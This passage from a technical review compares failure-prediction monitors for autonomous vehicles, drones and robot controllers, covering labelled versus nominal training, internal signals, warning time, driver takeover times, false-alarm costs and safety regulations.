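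Without failure examples, FIPER's guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. Conformal thresholds fitted to nominal data have the same limitation.

However, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) points out that developers can often collect failures during training and could use them to improve a monitor. Collecting failures is most realistic in a simulator or a controlled laboratory. Khatiri and colleagues' two test sets contain 163 unsafe flights, none of which damaged a real drone.

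## Do failure labels or internal signals make better predictors?

An autoencoder trained only on nominal data has no information about which anomalies lead to failure. Researchers have tried to supply this information with labelled examples of failure and signals from inside the system. Labelled failures can improve prediction a great deal, at least when new failures resemble the ones used in training. Internal signals can also predict failures well, but in the most careful comparison so far, a monitor that used only the system's outputs and basic driving data did at least as well.

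### The same signals with and without failures

The clearest evidence for training on failures comes from EvoEye, because Cheng and colleagues also built an autoencoder that uses the same signals. Both monitors read the messages between Apollo's modules, which contain the obstacles Apollo has detected, their predicted paths, Apollo's own planned path and its control commands.

The autoencoder learns only from collision-free frames, and its reconstruction error is the alarm score. EvoEye learns from frames labelled by whether a collision follows within three seconds. Its small networks turn each module's messages into a short list of numbers, and another network combines the lists from the last five frames (a quarter of a second) into a risk score between 0 and 1.

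The researchers simulated two situations, a highway where other cars cut in and brake suddenly, and an intersection where they turn or cross in front of the car. Six hours of simulation for each gave 36 collisions in 107 highway runs and 137 collisions in 177 intersection runs for training. The table shows the results for single frames from new runs, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate:

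| | Highway, autoencoder | Highway, EvoEye | Intersection, autoencoder | Intersection, EvoEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 11% | 49% | 23% | 65% |
| Precision | 6% | 22% | 33% | 71% |

Most of this gap probably comes from the labels, since the inputs are the same, though differences in network design may also contribute. At the intersection, a simple rule that uses no failure labels did better than the autoencoder. The rule divides the distance to another car by the closing speed, and it had an AUROC of 0.86. On the highway, it was almost useless.

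EvoEye's results look less impressive over whole runs. At the same setting, it caught all 25 highway collisions, but its precision implies that it also raised at least one alarm in 42 of the 50 safe runs. The autoencoder raised at least one in all 50. With a stricter threshold, set for a 1% false alarm rate, EvoEye raised alarms in 30 safe runs but missed four collisions.

EvoEye's median highway warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision. Its labels mark only the last three seconds as dangerous, so at least half of its first alarms came before the period it was trained to recognise. Some of these may have been useful early warnings, but a monitor that raises an alarm in 84% of safe runs will often raise one early by chance.

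### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

EvoEye uses its own errors to choose which new runs to simulate. For each past run, it calculates the average gap between its risk scores and the labels:

error = (1/n) · Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Here ŷᵢ is the risk score at frame i, yᵢ is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of frames. If a four-frame run has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and yᵢ is 1 only for the last two frames, the error is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.6)/4, or 0.4.

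The program then picks a past run at random. If similar runs have large or widely varying errors, it will probably simulate a slightly altered version of that run. Otherwise, it is more likely to try a completely new combination of speeds, positions and timings. After every 20 new runs, it retrains the monitor.

Cheng and colleagues compared six hours of this search with six hours of random simulation. The F1 scores for single frames were:

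| | Target false alarm rate | Before | After random runs | After EvoEye's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Highway | 1% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Intersection | 5% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Intersection | 1% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The largest gain was at the intersection with the stricter threshold, and it came mostly from having more data of any kind. On the highway, random runs didn't help, so choosing runs carefully mattered more. The search also helped the monitor catch dangerous frames it had originally missed. At the 5% setting, the monitor caught 31% of these on the highway and 48% at the intersection after retraining with the search, compared with 14% and 39% after retraining with random runs.

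Extra runs hardly changed the autoencoder's F1 score, which went from 0.08 to 0.07 on the highway and from 0.27 to 0.29 at the intersection. The autoencoder trains only on collision-free frames, so it can't learn from new collisions.

EvoEye can correct only the weak spots that show up in its simulations. The highway has 20 adjustable settings and the intersection has 10, so the search can find new ways for cars to cut in or cross, but it will never produce a pedestrian or an icy road. The test runs also come from these two situations. Training on the highway and testing at the intersection would have been an easy way to measure how much worse the monitor performs on unfamiliar collisions.

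### Adding failures to an autoencoder

A supervised autoencoder also learns from failures but keeps the reconstruction task. Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026), in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, use one to predict breakdowns in refrigerators. Besides the usual encoder and decoder, their network has a small part that predicts failure from the latent code. Training minimises the combined loss:

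loss = λ_rec · L_rec + λ_sup · L_sup

L_rec is the mean squared reconstruction error. L_sup is −log p if a failure follows within a chosen period and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the predicted probability of failure. If a failure follows, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 2.3.

The weights λ_rec and λ_sup balance reconstruction against failure prediction. The network is an ordinary autoencoder when λ_sup is zero and an ordinary classifier when λ_rec is zero, since the decoder then has no effect. When both weights are nonzero, the plentiful normal data can shape the latent space, while the failure term encourages the encoder to keep details that help predict failure.

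After training, the monitor's score is a probability of failure, not the reconstruction error. A final model calculates it from 32 latent numbers and its own recent estimates:

pₜ = σ(b + β · zₜ + Σₖ aₖ · pₜ₋ₖ)

Here zₜ is the latent code at time t, σ converts any number into a probability, and b, β and the aₖ are fitted weights. Including earlier estimates makes the probability less likely to jump up and down from one minute to the next.

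Benamirouche and colleagues trained this model on 17 simulated refrigerators and tested it on 10 others, which had 59 failures. It caught 36 (61%) and gave 24 false alerts. The researchers then refitted the final model to each of the ten refrigerators, starting from the original weights. After refitting, it caught 54 failures (92%) and gave 13 false alerts, but the average warning time fell from 133 hours to 101.

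The 92% is probably too optimistic. Refitting uses labelled failures from the same refrigerator, and the paper doesn't describe keeping any back for testing. The 92% may therefore partly measure how well the model fits failures it has already seen. The 61% is a better guide to performance on a new refrigerator, although the researchers also chose each refrigerator's threshold to get the best results.

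The study also doesn't show whether combining the two tasks helps, because it doesn't compare its model with an ordinary autoencoder or with a classifier that has no decoder. All the failures are simulated and fall into six types, and the study doesn't test the model on a type left out of training.

Such a test matters because a supervised monitor can ignore warning signs that were absent from its training failures. Suppose every training failure raised the compressor's electrical current. The model might learn to rely on the current and assign a low probability of failure when a leaking door seal at first changed only the humidity. An ordinary autoencoder might detect the unusual humidity, but it couldn't predict whether a breakdown would follow. A supervised autoencoder already has a decoder, so a developer could use its reconstruction error as a second alarm, but would then have to accept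 false alarms from both alarms.

### Does a monitor need access to internal signals?

Advani and colleagues tested whether internal signals improve monitors that already learn from labelled errors, using two driving networks. LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds. They counted a map as a failure if its lanes were off by more than half a metre on average, and a plan as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the path in the recorded drive.

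For LaneSegNet, the output-based monitor used 167 numbers that describe the finished map, such as the lanes' curvature, the consistency of their width and the network's confidence in them. For VAD, it used the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as an instruction to turn left. The AUROC values were:

| Information used | Lane maps | Planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| Internal signals | 0.780 | 0.868 |
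| Outputs and, for VAD, the car's motion and command | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

An AUROC of 0.868 shows that VAD's internal signals contain information about its failures, but VAD's planned path may contain the same information because it is calculated from those signals. To justify internal access, researchers need to show that adding internal signals improves a monitor that already makes good use of the outputs.

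Here, adding the internal signals slightly lowered both scores. A real monitor can overfit more easily when given hundreds of extra numbers, although extra information can't harm an ideal one. The differences were also small enough to be due to chance. For lane maps, the 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.035 to +0.008, and −0.016 to +0.027 when the researchers repeated the training five times, so a small benefit is still possible.

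Internal signals can predict failure better or worse than an output-based monitor, depending on which inputs that monitor uses. When collisions also counted as planning failures, the internal signals gave an AUROC of 0.844. This was higher than the AUROC of a monitor that used only the car's motion and command (0.753) or only the planned path and command (0.815). But the output-based monitor reached 0.900 when it used the motion, path and command together.

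ThirdEye outperformed SelfOracle on faulty driving networks, but this result doesn't show whether a trained monitor of the car's steering and speed would have done as well.

One objection to the audit is that the output-based monitor has an unfair advantage, because the planned path is part of both its input and the definition of failure. Advani and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of failure that depend on surroundings not included in that monitor's input. For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, the two monitors scored almost the same, with 0.703 for outputs and 0.705 for internal signals. For plans that touched the edge of the road, the scores were 0.818 for outputs, 0.780 for internal signals and 0.802 for both together.

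They also found that the driving command alone predicted errors in the car's direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors mostly happen in turns. Among sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor can therefore score well by detecting difficult manoeuvres, even if it cannot predict which of them will go wrong.

Labels made a clearer difference than internal access. On the same internal camera features from LaneSegNet, a novelty score, which measures how unusual the features are, had an AUROC of 0.679, while a classifier trained on error labels reached 0.753. On bird's-eye-view features, the figures were 0.729 and 0.773. For VAD, novelty scores on comparable features were near chance, at 0.50 and 0.53. The novelty scores use probability density instead of reconstruction error, so an autoencoder might do somewhat better or worse.

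The audit covers only two networks, and VAD planned from recordings without controlling the car. The monitors were small and used compressed internal features, so a larger one might extract more information. Even so, it makes sense for developers to try a good output-based monitor first, since it is easier to build and to keep using when the driving network changes.

EvoEye's results suggest that information from later in the system may improve prediction. The full version had an AUROC of 0.77 on the highway and 0.92 at the intersection, compared with 0.72 and 0.91 for a version that used only detected obstacles. But the extra information came from messages between modules, not from activity inside a neural network.

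### Current danger and the next action

Robots controlled by learned networks allow a broader comparison, because only some of their monitors learn from failures. ReAP, a robot monitor by Liu and colleagues, learns from failures but doesn't read the controller's internal signals. Its detector uses the current camera images to estimate whether a run is failing, and its predictor estimates the result of the robot's next actions.

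The detector compresses the images into a short description of the scene. The predictor uses this description and up to ten planned actions to estimate what the description will be after those actions, and the detector scores this estimate. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted score exceeds its threshold. If a gripper is about to knock over a cup, the current images may look normal, but the predicted score could trigger an alarm before the gripper moves.

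The training labels are based only on whether each run succeeded. Every image from a successful run is labeled 0, while the labels in a failed run rise steadily from 0 to 1. This is crude, because a robot can drop an object at any time, but it avoids treating the normal early part of a run as a failure. When the researchers instead labeled every image in a failed run 1, the detector's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.74 to 0.67, and its alarms came much later.

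The predictor seems to use the planned actions. When the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. In one test with 75 failed runs, the predictor caught 17 failures that the detector missed, and the detector caught 4 that the predictor missed. Together they caught 62 of the 75 failures but raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs.

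Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with several other monitors:

- **FIPER** combines novelty with uncertainty about the next action.
- **STAC** checks whether the robot's successive plans agree with each other.
- **RND** uses only novelty, which it measures in the same way as FIPER.
- **LogpZO**, from FAIL-Detect by Xu and colleagues (2025), is a density-based score that measures how far the robot's current state departs from successful runs.
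- **SAFE**, by Gu and colleagues (2025), is a classifier that reads the controller's internal signals and learns from both successes and failures.

The accuracy figures below are averages over four robot controllers, except that STAC could run on only three. The times are for one controller, π₀.₅, and include the 67 milliseconds that the controller itself needs:

| Monitor | Learns from failures | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy | Time per check |
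|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Yes | 0.80 | 0.71 | 81 ms |
| FIPER | No | 0.77 | 0.61 | 225 ms |
| RND | No | 0.73 | 0.63 | 83 ms |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.70 | 0.63 | 67 ms |
| LogpZO | No | 0.68 | 0.59 | 77 ms |
| STAC | No | 0.55 | 0.49 | 224 ms |

ReAP has the best averages, but its advantage in balanced accuracy comes mainly from one controller, Fast-WAM, where it scored 0.78 and FIPER scored 0.60. On the other three controllers, a monitor trained without failure examples was slightly more accurate. ReAP's more consistent advantage is that it usually warns earlier at similar accuracy.

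Failure labels and internal signals don't guarantee a better monitor. SAFE uses both, but it was slightly less accurate on average than RND, which learns only from successes. This was partly because Liu and colleagues gave SAFE the same gradually rising labels as ReAP. On OpenVLA, those labels made SAFE's alarms earlier but lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69.

STAC and FIPER are slow because they repeatedly sample alternative actions from the controller. ReAP's predictor adds only 14 milliseconds to the controller's running time. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds and can run without waiting for the controller.

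The comparison doesn't include an autoencoder, so it can't show where reconstruction error would rank. Like an autoencoder, RND and LogpZO learn only from successful runs, but they measure novelty differently, so their results are at best a rough guide to how an autoencoder would perform.

ReAP's results also depend on thresholds that vary with the fraction of the run completed. A robot can compute this fraction during a run only if the task has a fixed duration. With thresholds based on elapsed time instead, the detector's time-weighted accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

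On a real two-armed robot, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. It was the most accurate monitor on the first two tasks and tied with FIPER on the third. The cube monitor was trained on only 40 runs, so a useful monitor doesn't necessarily need a large collection of failures. But each test also had only 40 runs, which makes small differences between monitors unreliable.

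### New tasks and new controllers

The benefit of failure labels nearly disappeared on new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained the monitors on seven tasks with OpenVLA, then tested them on three others, using successful runs of the new tasks to set the thresholds. Balanced accuracy was 0.68 for ReAP and 0.66 for RND. Time-weighted accuracy was 0.57 for ReAP and 0.55 for RND, close to the 0.5 that a permanent alarm would get. On familiar tasks, it had been 0.70 and 0.58.

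ReAP still scored higher on average, but its lead was smaller than the variation in its scores between repeated trainings. The test doesn't separate the effects of new kinds of failure from those of new objects and surroundings, but it suggests that a supervised monitor may have little advantage over a novelty detector outside the conditions in which developers collected failure examples.

ReAP, unlike SAFE, can monitor a new controller without retraining, though it loses some accuracy. After training on runs by OpenVLA, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on π₀, compared with 0.87 when trained on π₀ directly. After training on π₀, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when trained on OpenVLA directly. ReAP can transfer because it needs only camera images and planned actions. SAFE reads 4,096 internal numbers from OpenVLA but 1,024 from π₀, so a developer would have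 to train a new version for each.

### A warning sign without a trained model

A monitor can also look for a general sign of instability, without failure labels or a neural network. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) tested this on drones with damaged propellers. Their method relies on critical slowing down, in which a system close to instability takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so each measurement tends to resemble the previous one more closely.

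The researchers measured this resemblance with the lag-1 autocorrelation of the rotor speeds:

r = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

where xₜ is the rotor speed at time t, after removing slow trends, and x̄ is its average. In a simple system where a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, r is roughly equal to that factor. If r is 0.5, the disturbance halves in one step. If r is 0.9, halving takes between six and seven steps.

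They calculated r over 0.6-second periods in 247 flights, with either no damage or 10% or 15% damage to one propeller. The drone lost control consistently at about 30% damage and occasionally at 15% during demanding manoeuvres. Rotor readings from damaged flights had a higher r than readings from undamaged flights 59% of the time with 10% damage and 76% of the time with 15% damage. These percentages are equivalent to AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.76 for detecting damage. None of the 247 flights ended in a crash, so we can't tell from them how many losses of control an alarm would catch or how early.

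The method needs no model of how the drone flies, but it does need nominal data. Van Beers and colleagues note that r is useful only in comparison with normal behaviour, and that a drone already close to instability would make a poor reference. Wind can also raise r, which makes it hard to tell wind from 10% damage. The value of r doesn't show how close the drone is to losing control. A similar drone with different flight software could still hover with 55% damage, so a threshold chosen for one controller may not suit another.

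This approach is best suited to gradual damage that the controller masks by compensating for it. It could complement an autoencoder that monitors the camera or the planned route, but it wouldn't help with a mistaken plan.

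## How much warning is enough, and what happens after an alarm?

How much warning a vehicle needs depends on what happens after the alarm. Automatic braking from 30 miles per hour on a dry road needs little more than a second, but a distracted driver may need seven to ten seconds to take over. The response also determines how many false alarms are tolerable, because some responses do almost no harm and others can cause a crash.

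### The time a response needs

Counting from the first sign of trouble, the time needed is:

time needed = detection delay + decision or takeover + manoeuvre

The detection delay occurs before the alarm, for example while the monitor averages its last few scores. Lead time starts at the alarm, so it only has to cover the decision and the manoeuvre.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) towards a stationary obstacle and would hit it L seconds after the alarm if nothing changed. The obstacle is then v · L metres away. The car covers v · t metres before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) metres while braking, so it stops in time if:

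L ≥ t + v/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time between the alarm and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. This table assumes that an automatic system starts braking after 0.3 seconds and a driver after 3 seconds:

| Road | Assumed deceleration | Warning needed, automatic braking | Warning needed, driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 1.3 s | 4.0 s |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 2.0 s | 4.7 s |
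| Icy | 1.5 m/s² | 4.8 s | 7.5 s |

With three seconds of warning, the obstacle is 40 metres away. On a dry road, the automatic system stops the car after 17 metres. The driver travels all 40 metres before touching the brake and hits the obstacle at full speed. On ice, even the automatic system needs more than three seconds of warning, and a camera monitor is especially likely to raise an alarm in wintry weather.

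The 2024 comparison of SelfOracle, ThirdEye and ensembles scored alarms up to three seconds before a failure. High recall that close to a failure is useful for automatic braking, but it is weak evidence that a driver could take over in time. The five-second reaction period in SelfOracle's original test would be enough for this driver on a dry or wet road.

A drone moving at 0.5 metres per second needs much less time to stop. With a deceleration of 2 m/s² and the same 0.3-second delay, it needs about 0.4 seconds of warning to stop and hover. But if its remote pilot needed 10 seconds to find the right screen, understand the scene and act, three seconds of warning would be far too short, and the drone would travel 5 metres before the pilot acted. If the drone hovers automatically at the alarm, the pilot's response time is limited only by the battery and the wind.

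Detection may be the slowest part of this response. In the earlier example of a drone swinging from side to side, Superialist's averaging delayed the alarm by 7.5 seconds, far longer than the drone needs to stop.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control after a request or a critical event. Average times varied widely. Drivers told to brake at a red stop sign averaged 0.87 seconds in one study, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown averaged 19.8 seconds in another.

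Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies found an average takeover time of 2.96 seconds. Drivers took longer when they had more time, averaging 1.14 seconds with 3 seconds available and 3.04 seconds with 7 available. Another review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but handled the situation better. It concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and a later review suggested that 10 seconds was adequate.

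Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links takeover alerts to a 64.7% reduction in takeover time, so an alarm can help even when a driver might eventually have noticed the problem.

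The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety margin. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some drivers take much longer than the mean, and that the collisions come from these outliers. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher, which gives a rough idea of the spread. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for reaction times, that gap implies that one driver in 20 takes at least about twice the mean and one in 100 takes at least about 2.7 times the mean. With a mean of 2.96 seconds, these drivers would need at least about 6 and 8 seconds, respectively, before they started to brake.

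Almost all the studies used simulators, so times on real roads may differ. Too much time can make drivers less alert, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, so warning every driver very early isn't a complete solution.

### What a false alarm costs

Most research on monitors for neural networks stops at the alarm, as Ferreira and colleagues note, and doesn't investigate what the vehicle should do next. The main options differ greatly in their costs:

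| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When the response can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Attention and, eventually, trust | The person has too little time to take over |
| Slow down | Some travel time | Following traffic is much faster |
| Stop | Delay and a risk of being hit from behind | The car is on a motorway, or the aircraft can't hover |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Lower speed or less capable driving | The simpler controller can't handle the situation |
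| Recompute a value | A little computing time | The vehicle must act before the new value is ready |

A vehicle that relies on cameras would usually still need a neural network to find the road and the obstacles, even after switching to a simpler controller. Ferreira and colleagues say that developers therefore usually fall back on a human driver or emergency braking. Handing control to a driver is hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

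Some responses repair or replace the input instead. Software can remove haze or noise from an image, and a vehicle with a failed sensor can use a backup. These methods need a monitor that identifies the cause, but a single reconstruction error indicates only that the input is unfamiliar.

A simple calculation shows when a risky response is worthwhile. Let p be the monitor's precision for failure, s the share of impending failures that the response prevents, and h the chance that the response itself causes an equally serious failure. Responding to every alarm reduces the number of failures only if:

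p · s > h

Suppose an emergency stop prevents 90% of impending crashes but has a 1% chance of causing one. Stopping at every alarm then prevents more crashes than it causes only if the monitor's precision is above 1.1%. The vehicle in the earlier example, which failed once every 100 hours, had about 1,200 false alarms for each failure, so stopping at every alarm would cause about 12 crashes to prevent at most one. Slowing down slightly could be worthwhile with the same monitor if it had only a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a crash.

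A vehicle can use two thresholds for the monitor's score. It could slow down when the score is moderate, and stop only when the score is very high or another sensor confirms the alarm.

### One pilot and 20 drones

False alarms add up quickly when one person supervises many vehicles. Khatiri and colleagues note that a remote pilot may monitor up to 20 drones at once, citing an approval that the US aviation regulator gave the delivery company Matternet for a test site in 2023.

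Superialist raised false alarms on about 10% of the safe test flights, which lasted a little over two minutes on average. A pilot watching 20 such flights at once, with a new drone taking off whenever one landed, would get nearly one false alarm a minute. If each took 30 seconds to check, the pilot would spend almost half the time on false alarms. If the false alarms came at random, another would arrive during more than a third of the checks.

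Everyday flights should be much easier than these tests. If they caused only a hundredth as many false alarms, the pilot would get one about every 110 minutes, which seems manageable, but a developer would have to measure the rate on ordinary routes. An automatic hover would also help, because one drone could wait safely, at least in calm air, while the pilot dealt with another drone.

### Recomputing a faulty value

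An autoencoder's alarm is easiest to use when the response uses few resources and fixes the cause. *MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with computing faults in a simulated drone. Radiation or unstable voltage can flip a bit in a processor without crashing the program, so the drone continues with a wrong number. Flipping one bit in the exponent of a stored coordinate could turn 2 metres into 131,072.

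The autoencoder monitors values that pass between the drone's perception, planning and control programs, such as waypoints, speeds and the estimated time to a collision. The monitor keeps only the sign and exponent of each value, because errors in the remaining digits have little effect, and then calculates the change since the previous reading. The encoder has layers of 13, 6 and 3 neurons. The threshold is the highest reconstruction error from flights without faults. When the error exceeds it, the drone discards the suspect result and recomputes its control command, which takes 0.46 milliseconds.

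The researchers compared this with a simpler detector that treats each value separately. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the changes in that value and raises an alarm if a new change is too many standard deviations from the mean. After an alarm, the drone reruns the stage that produced the value.

They tested both detectors in four environments, with one flipped bit per flight. The success rates come from 100 flights per environment without faults and 300 for each of the other rows:

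| | Factory | Farm | Sparse obstacles | Dense obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Fault, no detector | 91.7% | 97.3% | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Fault, Gaussian detector | 98.7% | 99.3% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| Fault, autoencoder | 99.3% | 100% | 95.0% | 84.7% |

Both detectors clearly helped. The autoencoder did slightly better in every environment, which Hsiao and colleagues attribute to its use of relationships between values. For example, a corrupted speed might be within its normal range but inconsistent with the planned waypoints. But the autoencoder had only 11 more successful flights across the 1,200 flown with each detector, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

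The detectors differed more clearly in computing time. Detection and recovery added at most 0.0062% with the autoencoder and 2.22% with the Gaussian detector, mainly because the Gaussian detector also caused the system to recompute the map, which takes about 289 milliseconds, and the route, which takes about 83 milliseconds.

These results don't depend much on the monitor's precision, because responding to a false alarm takes less than a millisecond. Recomputing works because the fault occurs only once, so the second calculation is normally correct. But if fog causes a driving network to make an error, running the network again on the same image will give the same wrong answer.

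### Stopping a robot that feeds people

*A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) describes a monitor intended to stop a feeding robot when something unusual happens, so a false alarm would interrupt a meal. The monitor uses 17 signals, including sound, the force on the spoon and the position of the person's mouth.

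The network combines an LSTM with a variational autoencoder. For each moment, the decoder outputs an expected value and a spread for every signal. The score is:

s = −log p(x; μ, Σ)

where x is the set of measurements, μ contains the expected values and Σ describes the spread. The same deviation therefore raises the score more when the network expects a signal to be steady.

Some parts of a normal feeding movement are harder for the autoencoder to reproduce than others, so the monitor changes its threshold during the movement. A separate model learns the usual score for each latent code, and the monitor adds a fixed margin c to get the threshold. Suppose the usual score is 2 while the spoon approaches and 8 when it touches the mouth. If c is 3, the thresholds are 5 and 11, so a score of 9 raises an alarm during the approach but not at the mouth. A fixed threshold of 11 would miss that problem,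 and lowering it to 5 would interrupt every normal mouthful.

The researchers tested the monitor on data from 1,555 feeding attempts with 24 able-bodied people, including 12 kinds of anomaly. Its AUROC was 0.871, compared with 0.827 for their previous method. Using all 17 signals instead of four hand-designed features raised the AUROC by 0.064.

An AUROC doesn't show how often the robot would interrupt someone. A monitor that gave a false alarm on 5% of mouthfuls would cause two unnecessary stops in a 40-mouthful meal. People with disabilities may also move differently from the able-bodied participants, which could cause more false alarms. Stopping before the spoon reaches the mouth is probably harmless, but stopping with the spoon inside could be uncomfortable or unsafe, so the robot may need to withdraw it instead.

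### Combining monitors with a remote operator

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that gives cars several levels of response to problems. Its function monitor compares the objects that different neural networks detect. Its anomaly monitor uses methods such as autoencoders to look for scenes unlike the training data. If the car can't resolve a problem, a remote operator can change its settings, order an emergency stop or drive it.

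The function monitor ignores disagreements outside a zone around the car. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, so the monitor responds only to objects that could soon matter. This should prevent many false alarms without reducing the time available for braking.

If the networks disagree, the car is meant to exclude the inconsistent one. If the scene is unfamiliar, the car is meant to switch to a simpler program that groups laser measurements into objects by their size and shape. That program uses no neural network, so it shouldn't share the network's blind spots, but it provides less information about what the objects are.

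The researchers tested the two monitors separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network identified the box as a truck, while the laser network didn't identify a vehicle. The function monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks, though, a majority vote can't determine which one is wrong.

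In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. After retraining with recordings of the scene, the system recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or stopped the car. Aslam and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the person was still in danger, so retraining is safe only if the car's normal driving software now stops for them.

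These demonstrations don't provide a false alarm rate or recall, and the researchers haven't yet tested the switch to the simpler program. The project therefore shows that the monitors can stop a real car in prepared situations, but not that the complete system makes driving safer.

A simulated driving study gives stronger evidence that timing matters, though its monitor isn't an autoencoder. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint. A monitor that checked only the current situation detected 41% of the mission problems and intervened about 30 times per run, but the success rate was 44%, the same as without a monitor. The monitor often intervened after the car had lost most of its chance to complete the route.

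Another monitor predicted the consequences of each command and, when they were bad, replaced the command with cautious lane-following or slowing. It intervened only about five times per run and raised the success rate to 73%. The remaining failures show that a cautious response isn't always enough, since a car can avoid a collision by slowing down and still fail to complete its route.

### What safety rules require

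In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take a safety-case approach, as described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

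GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the manufacturer's main duties as running a safety management system, testing the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and continuing to monitor and report on safety after release. It also describes accompanying guidance that covers normal driving, critical situations and failures. A related regulation, number 185, sets requirements for fallback responses and data recording.

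These duties apply to the whole driving system. A manufacturer that relied on an autoencoder in its safety case would presumably need evidence that the alarm came early enough and that the response worked, not just a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

Aslam and colleagues describe two older standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with unsafe behaviour in situations that developers didn't foresee, even when nothing has broken. A flipped bit falls mainly under ISO 26262, and a driving network confused by fog mainly under ISO 21448. Aslam and colleagues argue that both standards assume detailed specifications, which neural networks lack.

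Khatiri and colleagues explain that European rules divide drones into classes and flights into categories by technical features and operating limits. For small drones, these rules typically require less thorough safety assessments than traditional aviation standards, which scale the required checks to the potential risk.
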